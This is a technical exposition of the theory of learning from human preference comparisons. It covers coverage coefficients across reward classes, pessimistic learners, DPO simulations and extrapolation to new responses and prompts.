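Let $\mathcal R$ be the reward class. For a reward $r$ in it, write $e(x,y)=r^*(x,y)-r(x,y)$ for the amount by which $r$ underrates a response. Because comparisons reveal only differences, we measure the target policy $\pi$ against a fixed baseline policy $\nu$. For pairs that share a prompt, the coefficient is

$$C(\mathcal R,\pi,\nu)=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb E_x\big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\,e(x,y)-\mathbb E_{y\sim\nu}\,e(x,y)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{(x,y_1,y_2)\sim D}\big[(e(x,y_1)-e(x,y_2))^2\big]}}\right\}$$

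The numerator is how far $r$ underestimates the target's advantage over the baseline. The denominator is the root-mean-square error of $r$ on the reward gaps of the compared pairs. If the coefficient is 3, a reward with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on those gaps can underestimate the target's advantage by at most 0.3. If some reward in the class fits every compared pair exactly and still underestimates the target's advantage, the coefficient is infinite.

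The numerator has no absolute value, so rewards that overrate the target do not raise the coverage requirement. These rewards can be ignored because a pessimistic learner falls short of the target only when some plausible reward underrates it.

Errors in the numerator can cancel across prompts, as in the linear bound. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a stricter coefficient that averages the squared error under the target policy, so errors cannot cancel. This suits the paper's goal of recovering the target policy's whole distribution over responses, not just achieving a high average reward.

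### A pessimistic learner for any reward class

Zhan and colleagues pair the coefficient with an algorithm called FREEHAND, which has three steps:

1. Find the reward in the class that makes the recorded labels most probable.
2. Keep every reward in the class whose log-likelihood is within a fixed slack of that maximum.
3. Give each policy the lowest advantage over $\nu$ that any kept reward assigns to it, and return the policy for which this number is highest.

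For linear rewards this is nearly the same as pessimistic maximum likelihood, with a set defined by the likelihood in place of the ellipsoid. The guarantee follows by the same argument. If the true reward is among those kept, the returned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;C(\mathcal R,\pi,\nu)\cdot\varepsilon_D$$

where $\varepsilon_D$ is the largest root-mean-square error of any kept reward on compared pairs. Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this error is at most a constant times

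$$\frac1\gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is again the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward gaps, and $N$ is roughly the number of rewards needed to approximate the whole class to within $1/n$. $\log N$ is about $d$ for a linear class, up to a logarithmic factor, and 13.8 for a finite class of a million rewards.

The baseline policy has an advantage of zero over itself under every reward, so the policy that FREEHAND returns has a worst-case advantage of at least zero. It is therefore at least as good as the baseline whenever the true reward is among those kept. Zhan and colleagues recommend setting $\nu$ to the distribution behind one of the two responses in each pair. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) suggest the distribution of preferred responses, which is a better baseline policy.

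The third step is computationally hard in general, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge. To score each policy, the algorithm has to search all the kept rewards for the one that gives the policy its lowest value. Linear rewards make this search unnecessary because the lowest value has a closed form. For neural networks, Zhan and colleagues propose adding the log-likelihood to the objective as a penalty and alternating gradient steps on the policy and the reward.

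Rashidinejad and Tian avoid the alternation by adding an entropy bonus, which under regularity conditions turns the problem into a single loss function for the policy. Their guarantee contains $C^2+1$ where FREEHAND's has $C$, so it is about ten times looser when the coefficient $C$ is 10. The square appears because they fix the penalty's weight without knowing $C$.

### From known features to one number per response

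For a linear class, the error is $w\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $w$ is the error in the weights. If $u$ is the difference between the average features of $\pi$ and $\nu$, the ratio in the definition becomes $w\cdot u/\|w\|_{\Sigma_D}$. Its largest value over all $w$ is $\|u\|_{\Sigma_D^{-1}}$, the coverage coefficient we already have.

At the other extreme, the learner assumes nothing and gives each response its own free number. Take one prompt and draw a graph with a node for each response and an edge between any two responses that raters compared. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$. The squared denominator is then

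$$\sum_{i<j}p_{ij}(e_i-e_j)^2=e^\top L\,e$$

where $L$ is the graph's Laplacian matrix, with entries $-p_{ij}$ off the diagonal and the row sums of $p_{ij}$ on it. The coefficient is $\sqrt{(\pi-\nu)^\top L^{+}(\pi-\nu)}$, where $L^+$ inverts $L$ on the directions it covers. It is finite only if $\pi$ and $\nu$ give the same total probability to every connected part of the graph.

The squared coefficient between two responses is the electrical resistance between them when each edge is a resistor with conductance $p_{ij}$. Suppose there are ten responses and the comparisons are spread evenly over the edges. If the edges form a chain, the coefficient between its two ends is 9. If raters instead compare every response with one common response, the coefficient between any two of the others is 4.2. If they compare all 45 pairs, the coefficient between any two responses is 3.

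If raters never compare a response with any other, its reward can be anything. Even frequent comparisons can leave relative rewards undetermined. Suppose raters compare A with B and C with D thousands of times each, but never compare A or B with C or D. The data then determine the reward gap within each pair precisely, but C's reward could be 10 higher or 10 lower than A's.

Direct ratings do not have this problem. Li and colleagues treat ratings that give each response one number as a linear class with a separate feature for each prompt-response pair. In their setting, the loss then depends only on how often the data contain the response the target policy would choose.

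Each comparison also involves responses to only one prompt, so each prompt has its own graph. Under this reward class, no number of comparisons on other prompts provides information about a given prompt's rewards.

### Where the density ratio comes from

Suppose both responses in each pair come independently from $\mu$, and use $\mu$ as the baseline as well. For the class of all functions, the coefficient works out to

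$$C=\sqrt{\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\Big)^2\Big]-1\Big)}$$

with an average over prompts inside the root. Response coverage is therefore what remains of the coefficient when the reward class has no structure. Jiang and Xie make the corresponding point for offline reinforcement learning and note that the second moment of the ratio never exceeds its maximum. For best-of-8 sampling the maximum is 8 but the second moment is only 64/15, or 4.3, when individual responses are rare. The coefficient is then 1.3, compared with the bound of 2 that we derived from the maximum.

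With no structure at all, a coefficient of 1.3 is not enough to guarantee that best-of-8 is safe, because the guarantee multiplies the coefficient by the error on compared pairs. For this class, $\log N$ is of the order of the number of possible responses, so no realistic data set for text makes that error small. If we average over the comparisons actually collected instead of over $\mu$, the same failure appears in the coefficient, because nearly every response is an isolated node.

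The dependence on the density ratio is unavoidable in general. Zhan and colleagues prove that for any bound $C_\infty$ on the ratio and large enough $n$, every method loses at least a constant times $\sqrt{(C_\infty-1)/n}$ on some problem.

Even when a response's reward is the sum of scores for its parts, it is not always enough for the data to contain each part often without containing the combinations. Zhan and colleagues prove that there are problems with additive rewards and good coverage of every individual step on which every method keeps a constant loss, however many comparisons it has.

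For example, suppose each reply has a warm or curt greeting and a precise or vague answer. The data contain only warm, vague replies and curt, precise ones, and raters split evenly between them. This split is consistent with warmth and precision each being worth 1, which makes a warm, precise reply better than a curt, vague one by 2. It is also consistent with each being worth −1, which reverses the order. Each kind of greeting and each kind of answer appears in half of the replies, so the density ratio for each is at most 2, but the greeting and the answer never vary separately.

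Zhan and colleagues also analyze a setting in which raters compare single steps instead of whole responses. Coverage of individual steps matters more in this setting, but raters have to judge each step by how well the best possible policy would do after it. For language models, raters would have to judge individual tokens by their best continuations.

### What a larger class costs

The coefficient is a supremum over the reward class, so adding rewards to the class can raise it but cannot lower it. Adding rewards can also increase $N$. If the class contains only the true reward and versions of it shifted by a constant, the coefficient is 0 and the learner needs no data.

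In the three-response example, raters compared only $y_1$ with $y_2$. The coefficient for $y_3$ against $y_1$ was 2 with linear rewards. It is infinite if each response's reward is a separate free parameter, even though the data and the target are the same.

A smaller reward class requires a stronger assumption. FREEHAND's guarantee requires realizability, meaning that the class contains the true reward, and a smaller class may exclude a true reward that a larger one contains. A coefficient of 2 for a linear class is of little use if the true reward is not linear, so comparing coefficients across classes is fair only where we believe both classes contain the true reward.

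### Low-rank rewards

Between known features and no features is the assumption that features exist but nobody has written them down. Suppose a company has three standard replies to customer complaints (an apology, an apology with an explanation, and a refund) and that the true rewards are:

| | Apology | Explanation | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Broken item | 2 | 4 | 8 |
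| Double charge | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Each entry is a product $u_x v_y$, with $u=(1,2,3)$ for the complaints and $v=(1,2,4)$ for the replies. Such a matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one row. In a matrix of rank $k$, each prompt and each reply has a list of $k$ numbers, and the reward is the inner product of the two lists, neither of which is given to the learner.

If we could observe rewards directly, the first row and the first column would determine everything else through

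$$R_{xy}=\frac{R_{x1}\,R_{1y}}{R_{11}}$$

For a refund after a double charge, this gives 3 × 4 / 1 = 12. These five entries are enough, but not every choice of five works. For example, knowing the four entries in the top left corner and the one in the bottom right leaves the rest of the refund column and the double-charge row undetermined.

For a rank-one matrix with no zero entries, we can again use a graph, with a node for each prompt and each reply and an edge for each observed entry. Knowing $u_x$ and the entry for prompt $x$ and reply $y$ gives $v_y$, so we can pass from node to node along the edges. The observed entries determine the matrix exactly when the graph is connected.

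For rank $k$ it is enough to know the entries of $k$ rows $I$ and $k$ columns $J$, provided the block where they cross is invertible:

$$R_{xy}=R_{xJ}\,(R_{IJ})^{-1}\,R_{Iy}$$

With 1,000 prompts, 1,000 replies and rank 5, this takes 9,975 of the million entries.

Raters who compare replies reveal only gaps within a row. Subtracting the first column leaves gaps of 1 and 3 for the late parcel, 2 and 6 for the broken item, and 3 and 9 for the double charge. The subtraction replaces $v_y$ with $v_y-v_1$ and leaves $u_x$ unchanged, so the matrix of gaps is still a product and its rank cannot rise. Suppose raters compare the apology with the explanation on all three complaints, but compare the apology with the refund only on the late parcel. These four gaps determine all six. For the double charge, the refund beats the apology by 3 × 3 / 1 = 9, although nobody compared the refund with another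 reply on that complaint.

With one free number per prompt and reply, that refund would be an isolated node. With known features, it would still be covered, and we could predict its gap more precisely. When the features are unknown and each of the four gaps has a standard error of 0.1, the predicted gap of 9 has a standard error of about 1.0, mostly because we divide by the smallest gap. If we already knew that a refund is three times as far from an apology as an explanation is, the standard error would be 0.3. For small errors, and with comparisons spread evenly over the four pairs, the coefficient is about 20 with unknown features and 6 with known ones.

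Coverage of a low-rank class also depends on the true rewards, unlike coverage for linear rewards with known features. If customers with late parcels did not care whether they received an explanation, the gap in the denominator would be zero and the formula would fail. A developer therefore cannot check before buying labels whether the data will cover a low-rank class, as they could for linear rewards by computing $\Sigma_D$.

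The larger limitation is that low rank helps us generalize only from one prompt to another. If no rater compared a reply on any prompt, the data don't constrain its $v_y$, so they don't constrain any reward in its column. Most answers a language model writes make sense for only one prompt, so each would have its own column with at most a few observations. The assumption is more natural for a fixed menu of replies, or for types of response such as "refuses" or "asks a clarifying question", than for free text.

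### Raters with different tastes

The rows of the matrix can also be raters. Each rater $a$ then has her own weights $\theta_a$ on $d$ known features. If all raters' weights lie in a $k$-dimensional space, we can write $\theta_a=Uw_a$, where $U$ holds $k$ shared dimensions of taste and $w_a$ holds rater $a$'s $k$ coordinates. For 1,000 raters and 4,096 features, setting $k=5$ reduces the number of parameters from 4.1 million to about 25,000.

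A comparison with feature difference $z$ informs $w_a$ only through $U^\top z$. Once the pooled data have determined $U$, each rater's own comparisons need to vary along $k$ directions instead of $d$. If people's tastes in legal advice track their tastes elsewhere, we can predict how much someone values a precise legal citation without showing her one. But her weight on precise citations is unconstrained until she compares pairs that differ in them if that taste is an independent dimension.

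Fitting the model requires a record of who gave each label. Without one, a developer can only fit a single reward to everyone, and that reward may not be the average of the raters' rewards. Suppose one response's reward is 5 higher than another's for a quarter of raters and 1 lower for the rest. On average it is 0.5 higher. But the first group prefers that response 99% of the time and the second 27%, so it wins only 45% of comparisons in the pooled data, and the fitted reward ranks it lower. More comparisons from the same raters make this wrong ranking more certain.

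### Sparse and kernel classes

In a sparse class, the reward depends on only $s$ of the $d$ features, but the learner does not know which. The error in the weights is the difference between two sparse vectors, so it has at most $2s$ nonzero entries. The comparisons therefore only need to distinguish the true features from every other set of $s$ features, rather than vary along every direction in feature space. Picking 10 features out of 4,096 adds about 68 to $\log N$, far less than the 4,096 weights of the full linear class. But sparsity does not help if a true feature always varies together with another feature, because the learner can swap one for the other and fit the data equally well.

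A kernel class uses a measure of similarity between responses instead of an explicit list of features. Its rewards are weighted sums of similarities, with a limit on their overall size. The measure can imply infinitely many features, which no finite data set can fully cover, so the size limit has to bound the error in the directions the data miss. Coverage then depends on how close a response is to those in the data. With the common Gaussian kernel, the similarity is 0.61 at a distance of one length-scale and 0.01 at three. If we knew the reward of one response exactly, our uncertainty about another would be 20% smaller at one length-scale, but less than 0.01% smaller at three. With a linear reward, however, we can extrapolate any distance along a direction that the data cover.

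### Eluder dimension

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to measure how long a learner who chooses what to observe can keep getting results that earlier observations didn't predict. For comparisons, call a pair of responses $\varepsilon$-independent of earlier pairs if two rewards in the class can assign it gaps that differ by more than $\varepsilon$, even though the squared differences between their gaps on the earlier pairs sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$. The eluder dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is $\varepsilon'$-independent of those before it, for some $\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$. It is about $d$, up to a logarithmic factor, for a $d$-dimensional linear class, and about the number of responses for a class with a separate free parameter for each response.

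A data set can have poor coverage even if the reward class has a small eluder dimension. The linear class with two features has an eluder dimension of about 2, but a million comparisons along one direction don't determine the reward along the other. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) explains that theories of learning from fixed data use conditions on coverage in place of conditions on exploration. It proves that if some data distribution would keep the density ratio bounded for every policy, a learner that gathers its own data can explore efficiently, even without knowing that distribution. Coverage of a single good policy is often enough for learning from fixed data, but it is not enough to guarantee efficient exploration.

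Their condition would be hard to meet for whole responses. If policies are unrestricted, one of them always produces the response that is least likely under the data distribution, so the bound is at least the number of possible responses.

### Features that the learner also has to learn

The discussion of the linear class so far assumed a fixed $\phi$, but Zhu and colleagues concede that InstructGPT-style training does not guarantee this. If training can choose among several feature maps, the reward class is the union of the linear classes they define, and the coefficient is the largest that any reward in the union produces.

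For a flexible neural network this union can be enormous. Suppose the network receives an embedding of each response, scaled to length 1, and has one more hidden unit than it needs to represent the true reward. The extra unit can add or subtract a multiple of

$$\max\{0,\ \phi(y_0)\cdot\phi(y)-b\}$$

where $y_0$ is any response whose embedding differs from those of all compared responses. Set $b$ to the highest similarity between $y_0$ and a compared response, and the unit is silent on all the data but active at $y_0$. The coefficient for a policy that writes $y_0$ is therefore infinite. If the weight on the unit is at most 10, the resulting error is at most 0.1 when $b=0.99$ and at most 5 when $b=0.5$. FREEHAND's guarantee formally allows neural reward classes, but for a class this flexible it offers little beyond the neighbourhood of the compared responses. If such a network extrapolates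 well, the reason must be that training favours some of the rewards that fit the data over others, which the coefficient ignores.

Two candidate features are enough to cause the same problem. Suppose the true reward is a response's quality, and in every compared pair the better response is one unit higher in quality and one unit longer. The target policy improves quality by 2 without changing length. If the learner knows quality is the only feature, the coefficient is 2. If the learner may choose either quality or length, the reward "length" fits every comparison as well as the true reward does but shows no improvement for the target policy. The numerator is then 2 and the denominator is 0, so the coefficient is infinite.

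Pessimism reduces the loss in quality but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the learner can choose among three policies: the target, which raises quality by 2 and leaves length unchanged; one that adds 5 units of padding without improving quality; and one that raises both quality and length by 1. Their lowest values under the two rewards are 0, 0 and 1, so FREEHAND picks the third policy and gains 1 unit of quality instead of 2. A learner that relies only on whichever feature it happened to fit may choose the padding policy and gain no quality.

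A theorem by Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, may seem to avoid this problem. They study how to learn an environment's transitions, meaning the probabilities of the next state $s'$ after an action $a$ in state $s$. They assume that these probabilities have the low-rank form $\mu^*(s')\cdot\phi^*(s,a)$, with both factors unknown. Their learner keeps every pair of candidate factors that fits the data well and chooses a policy by its worst case. In the guarantee, coverage depends only on the true features:

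$$\bar C=\sup_{w}\frac{w^\top\,\mathbb E_{\pi}[\phi^*\phi^{*\top}]\,w}{w^\top\,\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[\phi^*\phi^{*\top}]\,w}$$

The number of candidate feature maps enters only through its logarithm, so a million candidates add 13.8. Since $\phi^*$ is unknown, the learner cannot compute $\bar C$ or check that it is small. In the quality-or-length problem, an analogous coefficient computed from the true feature would be finite, even though the data cannot identify that feature.

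Another factor in the bound resolves this, the largest ratio $\pi(a|s)/\pi_b(a|s)$ between the target policy's probability of an action and that of the policy that collected the data. In the low-rank form, the distribution of the next state is linear in the true features $\phi^*$ of the previous state and action, so coverage of those features accounts for the states the target policy reaches. But the error at the next state also depends on the action taken there and need not be linear in $\phi^*$, so only the action ratio can relate the error under the data to the error under the target policy.

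When a language model's whole response is a single action, there is no previous step. The prompt distribution does not depend on the policy, so only the action ratio remains, which is response coverage. Uehara and Sun also assume the reward is known, whereas learning from comparisons means estimating an unknown reward. Their theorem therefore does not show that coverage in the true features is enough to learn a reward when the features are unknown.

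Solving the quality-or-length problem requires pairs in which the two features do not vary together. Suppose 1% of pairs differ by one unit of quality but not in length, and the rest are as before. The reward "length" now has a root-mean-square error of $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, so the coefficient drops from infinity to 2/0.1 = 20. It would also be 20 if the learner fitted weights on both features, so knowing that only one of them matters does not reduce the coverage requirement. If the learner knows that the feature is quality, the coefficient is still 2. Since the error on compared pairs shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, a learner that has to find the feature needs about a hundred times as many comparisons as one that knows it for the same guarantee, unless the developer collects more pairs that separate quality from length.

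## How far structure permits extrapolation to new responses and new prompts

Training can make unseen responses more likely whether or not the comparisons provide any information about them. Song and colleagues show this in two small simulations, one with rewards that are linear in known features and one with an unrelated reward for each response. Both use a single prompt, and raters compare pairs from only half of the possible responses.

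### Unseen responses with and without features

The linear simulation has 100 responses with 16 features each. Song and colleagues chose 99 of the feature vectors at random, scaled so that each vector's absolute values sum to 1, and set the last one to (1, 0, ..., 0). The true weight is 5 on the first feature and a random number between −2 and 2 on each of the others. The last response therefore has a reward of 5, the highest possible, because no weight is larger than 5 and the absolute feature values sum to 1. Simulated raters labelled 10,000 pairs, all from the first 50 responses, so none of the comparisons included the best one.

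Song and colleagues trained one policy in the usual two steps, fitting a reward and then maximizing it with a KL penalty toward a uniform reference policy. They trained another with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model and adjusts the policy itself to minimize the average over comparisons of

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

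This is the Bradley-Terry loss with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward. With both methods, the probability of the best response rose during training, while the average log-probability of a random subset of the preferred responses fell.

The coverage coefficient explains why this worked. If we generate the random vectors by rescaling normal draws, the coefficient of the best response relative to an average compared response is about 11. We can then estimate the best response's lead of about 5 from the 10,000 comparisons with a standard error of about 0.25.

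In this problem, most of the preferred responses should lose probability. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, so a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z$. With $\beta=1$ and our normal draws, that threshold is about 0.96. The best response goes from 1% to about 57%, and only one or two of the 50 compared responses exceed the threshold. The rest lose probability, including many that won most of their comparisons.

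The unstructured simulation has 500 responses, each with an independently chosen reward between −10 and 10. Raters labelled 10,000 pairs from the first 250 responses, and Song and colleagues trained a policy on these pairs with DPO for 5,000 iterations. The average probability of the other 250 responses rose, although the comparisons contained no information about their rewards. The best compared response has a reward of about 9.9 and the uncompared responses average about 0, so moving 10 percentage points of probability from that best response to the uncompared ones lowers the expected reward by about 1.

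DPO's loss allows a policy to shift probability to responses that raters never compared, because it depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses. Suppose a policy gives A 40%, B 10% and C 50%, and raters compared only A with B. Changing the probabilities to 20%, 5% and 75% leaves the loss the same, however good or bad C is.

Whether probability moves to uncompared responses depends on details of training. If each response has its own softmax score, plain gradient descent raises the preferred response's score by as much as it lowers the other's. The average score of the compared responses then stays constant, and from a uniform start the uncompared responses can only end up with less probability. The rise in their probability that Song and colleagues found must therefore come from a different parameterization, starting point or optimizer. One possible cause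 is their formula for the policy, which as printed lacks the exponentials of a softmax. Without them, the total weight of the compared responses tends to shrink as their probabilities spread apart, which makes the uncompared ones more likely.

### When preferred responses become less likely

Several groups reported in 2024 that DPO can lower the probability a language model gives to both responses in a pair, even though its loss is lower when the model favours the preferred one. Song and colleagues use the linear simulation to explain this result.

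Part of the drop is arithmetic. If both responses come from the reference policy, the average change in their log-probability is

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\le 0$$

For example, if a policy's probabilities for two responses change from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the log-probabilities change by +0.59 and −1.61, an average of −0.51, even though no third response is involved. An earlier explanation assumed that the preferred responses alone have the same distribution as the reference policy's samples, in which case the average log-probability of the preferred responses has to fall. Song and colleagues object that it is more realistic to assume that the reference policy generates both responses in a pair.

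Without that assumption, the preferred responses can lose probability on average for other reasons. The policy may have shifted probability to a few compared responses that beat nearly all the others, or to responses outside the data. A shift outside the data is correct when shared features identify the new responses as better, as in the linear simulation, and an error when nothing connects them to the comparisons. The log-probabilities of the compared responses can be identical whether the shift is correct or an error, so a developer has to sample new responses from the trained policy and have raters judge them.

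### New combinations, larger values and missing directions

With a linear reward, how far we can extrapolate depends on which feature differences raters have compared. Take again the rater whose reward is 0.5 times accuracy plus 0.2 times brevity. Suppose she makes 500 comparisons between replies with accuracy 8 and 6, both with brevity 4, and 500 between replies with brevity 6 and 4, both with accuracy 6. All the replies are equally polite. We can then work out how precisely the data determine the lead of some new replies over the reply with accuracy 6 and brevity 4:

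| New reply | True lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 8, brevity 6 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy 6, brevity 10 | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy 6, brevity 4, more polite | depends on the weight of politeness | no limit from the data |

The reply with accuracy 8 and brevity 6 combines two feature values that the rater has already seen, but not together. Its predicted lead is the sum of two gaps that she judged separately, so the prediction's error combines the errors in those two judgments. This works only because accuracy and brevity varied separately, unlike warmth and precision in the earlier example.

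The reply with brevity 10 lies further along a direction in which the comparisons varied. It is three times as far from brevity 4 as the compared reply was, so its lead and the standard error are both three times as large, and we are just as sure that it is better. But the absolute error also matters, because policy training raises $e$ to the power $r/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, being off by one standard error changes the odds between the two replies by a factor of 2.5 at brevity 6 and 15 at brevity 10. The calculation also assumes that a point of brevity is worth as much between 6 and 10 as between 4 and 6, which we cannot test with these comparisons.

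For politeness, which the comparisons never varied, there is no guarantee at any distance.

For a linear reward and a single prompt, a response can beat the best compared response only if its feature vector lies outside the convex hull of the compared responses, which is the set of all weighted averages of their feature vectors. A response inside the hull has a reward equal to a weighted average of the compared rewards, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The common rule of thumb that interpolating between data points is safe and going beyond them is not would therefore forbid every improvement on the best compared response.

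The best response in Song and colleagues' linear simulation lies outside this hull. Its feature vector (1, 0, ..., 0) is a corner of the set of vectors whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1, so no weighted average of other vectors in that set can equal it. The first feature of a random response has an average absolute value of 1/16, so the best response's first feature is about sixteen times the typical size. The policy could find this response only by extrapolating a long way in a direction that the comparisons covered.

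### From one prompt to another

Features that depend only on the prompt, such as its topic or difficulty, add the same constant to the reward of every response to that prompt, so comparisons between those responses cannot determine the features' weights. This matters only if a developer compares rewards across prompts, for instance to find those on which a model performs worst. A response with a learned reward of 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with a learned reward of 2 on another. Zhu and colleagues mainly study comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but they note that their results extend to comparisons across prompts, which would provide information about these weights.

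Weights on features of the response carry over to new prompts, because all prompts share them. The difference covariance averages over all comparisons, so different prompts can cover different directions. Suppose raters compare replies that differ only in accuracy on questions about photosynthesis, and replies that differ only in brevity on questions about inflation. The data determine both weights, which we can then use to rank replies to a question about volcanoes. Even with a single comparison per prompt, thousands of prompts can cover thousands of directions.

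Pessimistic maximum likelihood has a guarantee only for the reward averaged over prompts. Suppose its average loss relative to the best policy is at most 0.1. The best policy is at least as good on every prompt, so no loss is negative, and at most 10% of prompts can have a loss of 1 or more. But a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the total could have a loss of 10. If the comparison policy is good on average but not best on each prompt, gains on some prompts can offset losses on others, so the guarantee doesn't limit the loss for any single kind of prompt.

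Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, use a stricter condition that applies to each prompt and response separately. Their coefficient $D$ is the smallest number for which any two rewards $r$ and $r'$ in the class satisfy

$$\big(r'(x,y)-r(x,y)\big)^2\;\le\;D^2\;\mathbb E_{x',\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(r'(x',y')-r(x',y')\big)^2\Big]$$

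for every prompt $x$ and response $y$. If $D$ is 10 and the root-mean-square error on the data is 0.1, the error is at most 1 everywhere, including on prompts that nobody sampled. They state this condition for raters who score responses directly, so for comparisons we would replace the rewards with reward gaps.

Under the stricter condition, even an optimal design for a linear class reduces $D^2$ only to about the number of features, up to a constant. With 4,096 features, $D$ is then about 64, so the error on the worst prompt and response can be 6.4 when the average error is 0.1.

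### A new mix of prompts

The bound on the error in the weights depends only on the comparisons, not on the prompts that the policy will receive later. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm therefore takes a prompt distribution $q$ as a separate input, though their theorem sets $q$ to the distribution of the training prompts. For any other $q$, the same proof gives

$$J_q(\pi)-J_q(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2f\cdot\Big\|\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\big[\bar\phi(x,\pi)-\bar\phi(x,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big\|_{(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1}}$$

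where $J_q$ is the average true reward on the new prompts, $\bar\phi(x,\pi)$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses to $x$, and $f$ is the bound on the weight error. The new prompts can be entirely different from the old ones, as long as the same features and true weights apply to them.

We also have to compute the reference vector from the new prompts, by averaging the feature vectors of the reference policy's responses to them. If we kept the vector from the old prompts, a change of topic would look like a large move in a direction with no coverage, even though topic has no effect on which response is best.

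The same comparisons can cover one mix of prompts well and another badly. Suppose 49.5% of comparisons vary accuracy by one unit, 49.5% vary brevity by one unit, and 1% vary whether the reply cites a source. On general questions, the target policy raises accuracy by one unit and adds a citation to 2% of its replies, which gives a coefficient of 1.4. On legal questions, it raises accuracy by one unit and always adds a citation, which gives a coefficient of 10.1 and makes the guarantee seven times looser.

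The guarantee can also fail when every new prompt is of a familiar kind but the mix changes, because errors that cancelled under the old mix may no longer cancel. Suppose the two responses in each comparison never differed in whether they included a safety warning, and the target policy adds a warning on half the prompts and removes one on the other half. If the prompts where it adds a warning grow to 90% of the total, the average change goes from 0 to +0.8. The comparisons don't cover this direction, so the coefficient becomes infinite.

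The developer needs the new prompts, but not labels for them, because $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest pessimistic value on $q$. The bound does not apply to a policy chosen for its pessimistic value on the old mix.

### A trait that raters like on some prompts and dislike on others

Suppose humour raises the reward by 1 in a casual chat and lowers it by 1 in a condolence letter. If all the comparisons come from casual chats and the reward class has a single feature for humour, the fitted weight will be close to 1. The model will predict that a joke improves a condolence letter. Pessimism does not prevent this error, because the comparisons often varied humour and so its coverage coefficient is small.

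The estimate for condolence letters can be wrong even when the data includes some. Suppose they make up 10% of 10,000 comparisons, each between a humorous reply and a serious one. The fitted weight is 0.78 with a standard error of about 0.02, so the confidence interval for condolence letters is far from the true value of −1. More data in the same proportions narrows the interval but does not move its centre. The developer could still notice the error by checking condolence letters separately, because the model predicts that raters prefer the humorous letter 68% of the time, and they actually do so 27% of the time. This check is impossible if the data contains no condolence letters.

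The solution is to use interaction features, which combine a property of the prompt with a property of the response. Here we replace humour with two features, humour in a casual chat and humour in a condolence letter. The 1,000 comparisons of letters then give the second feature a weight of −1, with a standard error of about 0.07. Without such comparisons, a single humour feature would lead to a confident error about jokes in letters. With the two features, the coverage coefficient for adding a joke to a letter is infinite, so a pessimistic learner has no reason to add one.

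If each kind of prompt has its own weights, each kind also needs its own comparisons. With 20 traits and 50 kinds of prompt, there are 1,000 weights instead of 20. Data on casual chats then provide no information about condolence letters, even for traits that raters value equally in both.

A shared property of prompts can reduce the data we need. Suppose the value of humour falls linearly from 1 at formality 0 to −1 at formality 1. We need only two features, humour and humour times formality. With 500 comparisons at formality 0 and 500 at formality 0.5, we can predict the value of −1 at formality 1 with a standard error of about 0.2, without any data at that level. But this replaces the assumption that humour has the same value everywhere with the assumption that its value changes linearly with formality, and we cannot test linearity with comparisons at only two levels.

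### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

A developer who can keep collecting labels can extrapolate gradually, over several rounds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* analyzes a procedure that starts from the reference policy. In each round, the procedure samples new pairs of responses from the current policy, has raters compare them, and fits the next policy to these comparisons with DPO. This is called on-policy learning because the responses come from the policy being trained.

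The paper assumes that the true reward is linear in known features and that policies have the form $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi}$. It measures the variation in a policy's responses with $V(\pi)$, the covariance of their features within each prompt, averaged over prompts. This is half the covariance of the feature difference between two responses sampled independently from $\pi$ for the same prompt. The coverage of the target policy $\pi^*$ by $\pi$ is the smallest $C$ for which $w^\top V(\pi^*)\,w\le C\,w^\top V(\pi)\,w$ for every $w$.

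The variation in features under the target policy, $V(\pi^*)$, determines how much an error in the weights changes the policy. If the weights are wrong by a small vector $w$, the KL divergence between the learned policy and the target is about $\tfrac12 w^\top V(\pi^*)\,w$.

The paper proves that every purely offline method, which sees only pairs from the reference policy, needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons on some problem to estimate the weights to within $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the worst coverage of the target by any policy whose weights are within a given distance $R$ of the target's. In the problem used to prove this lower bound, each response has its own feature, so comparisons provide no information about unseen responses. The proof therefore does not show that offline learning needs this many comparisons when responses share features.

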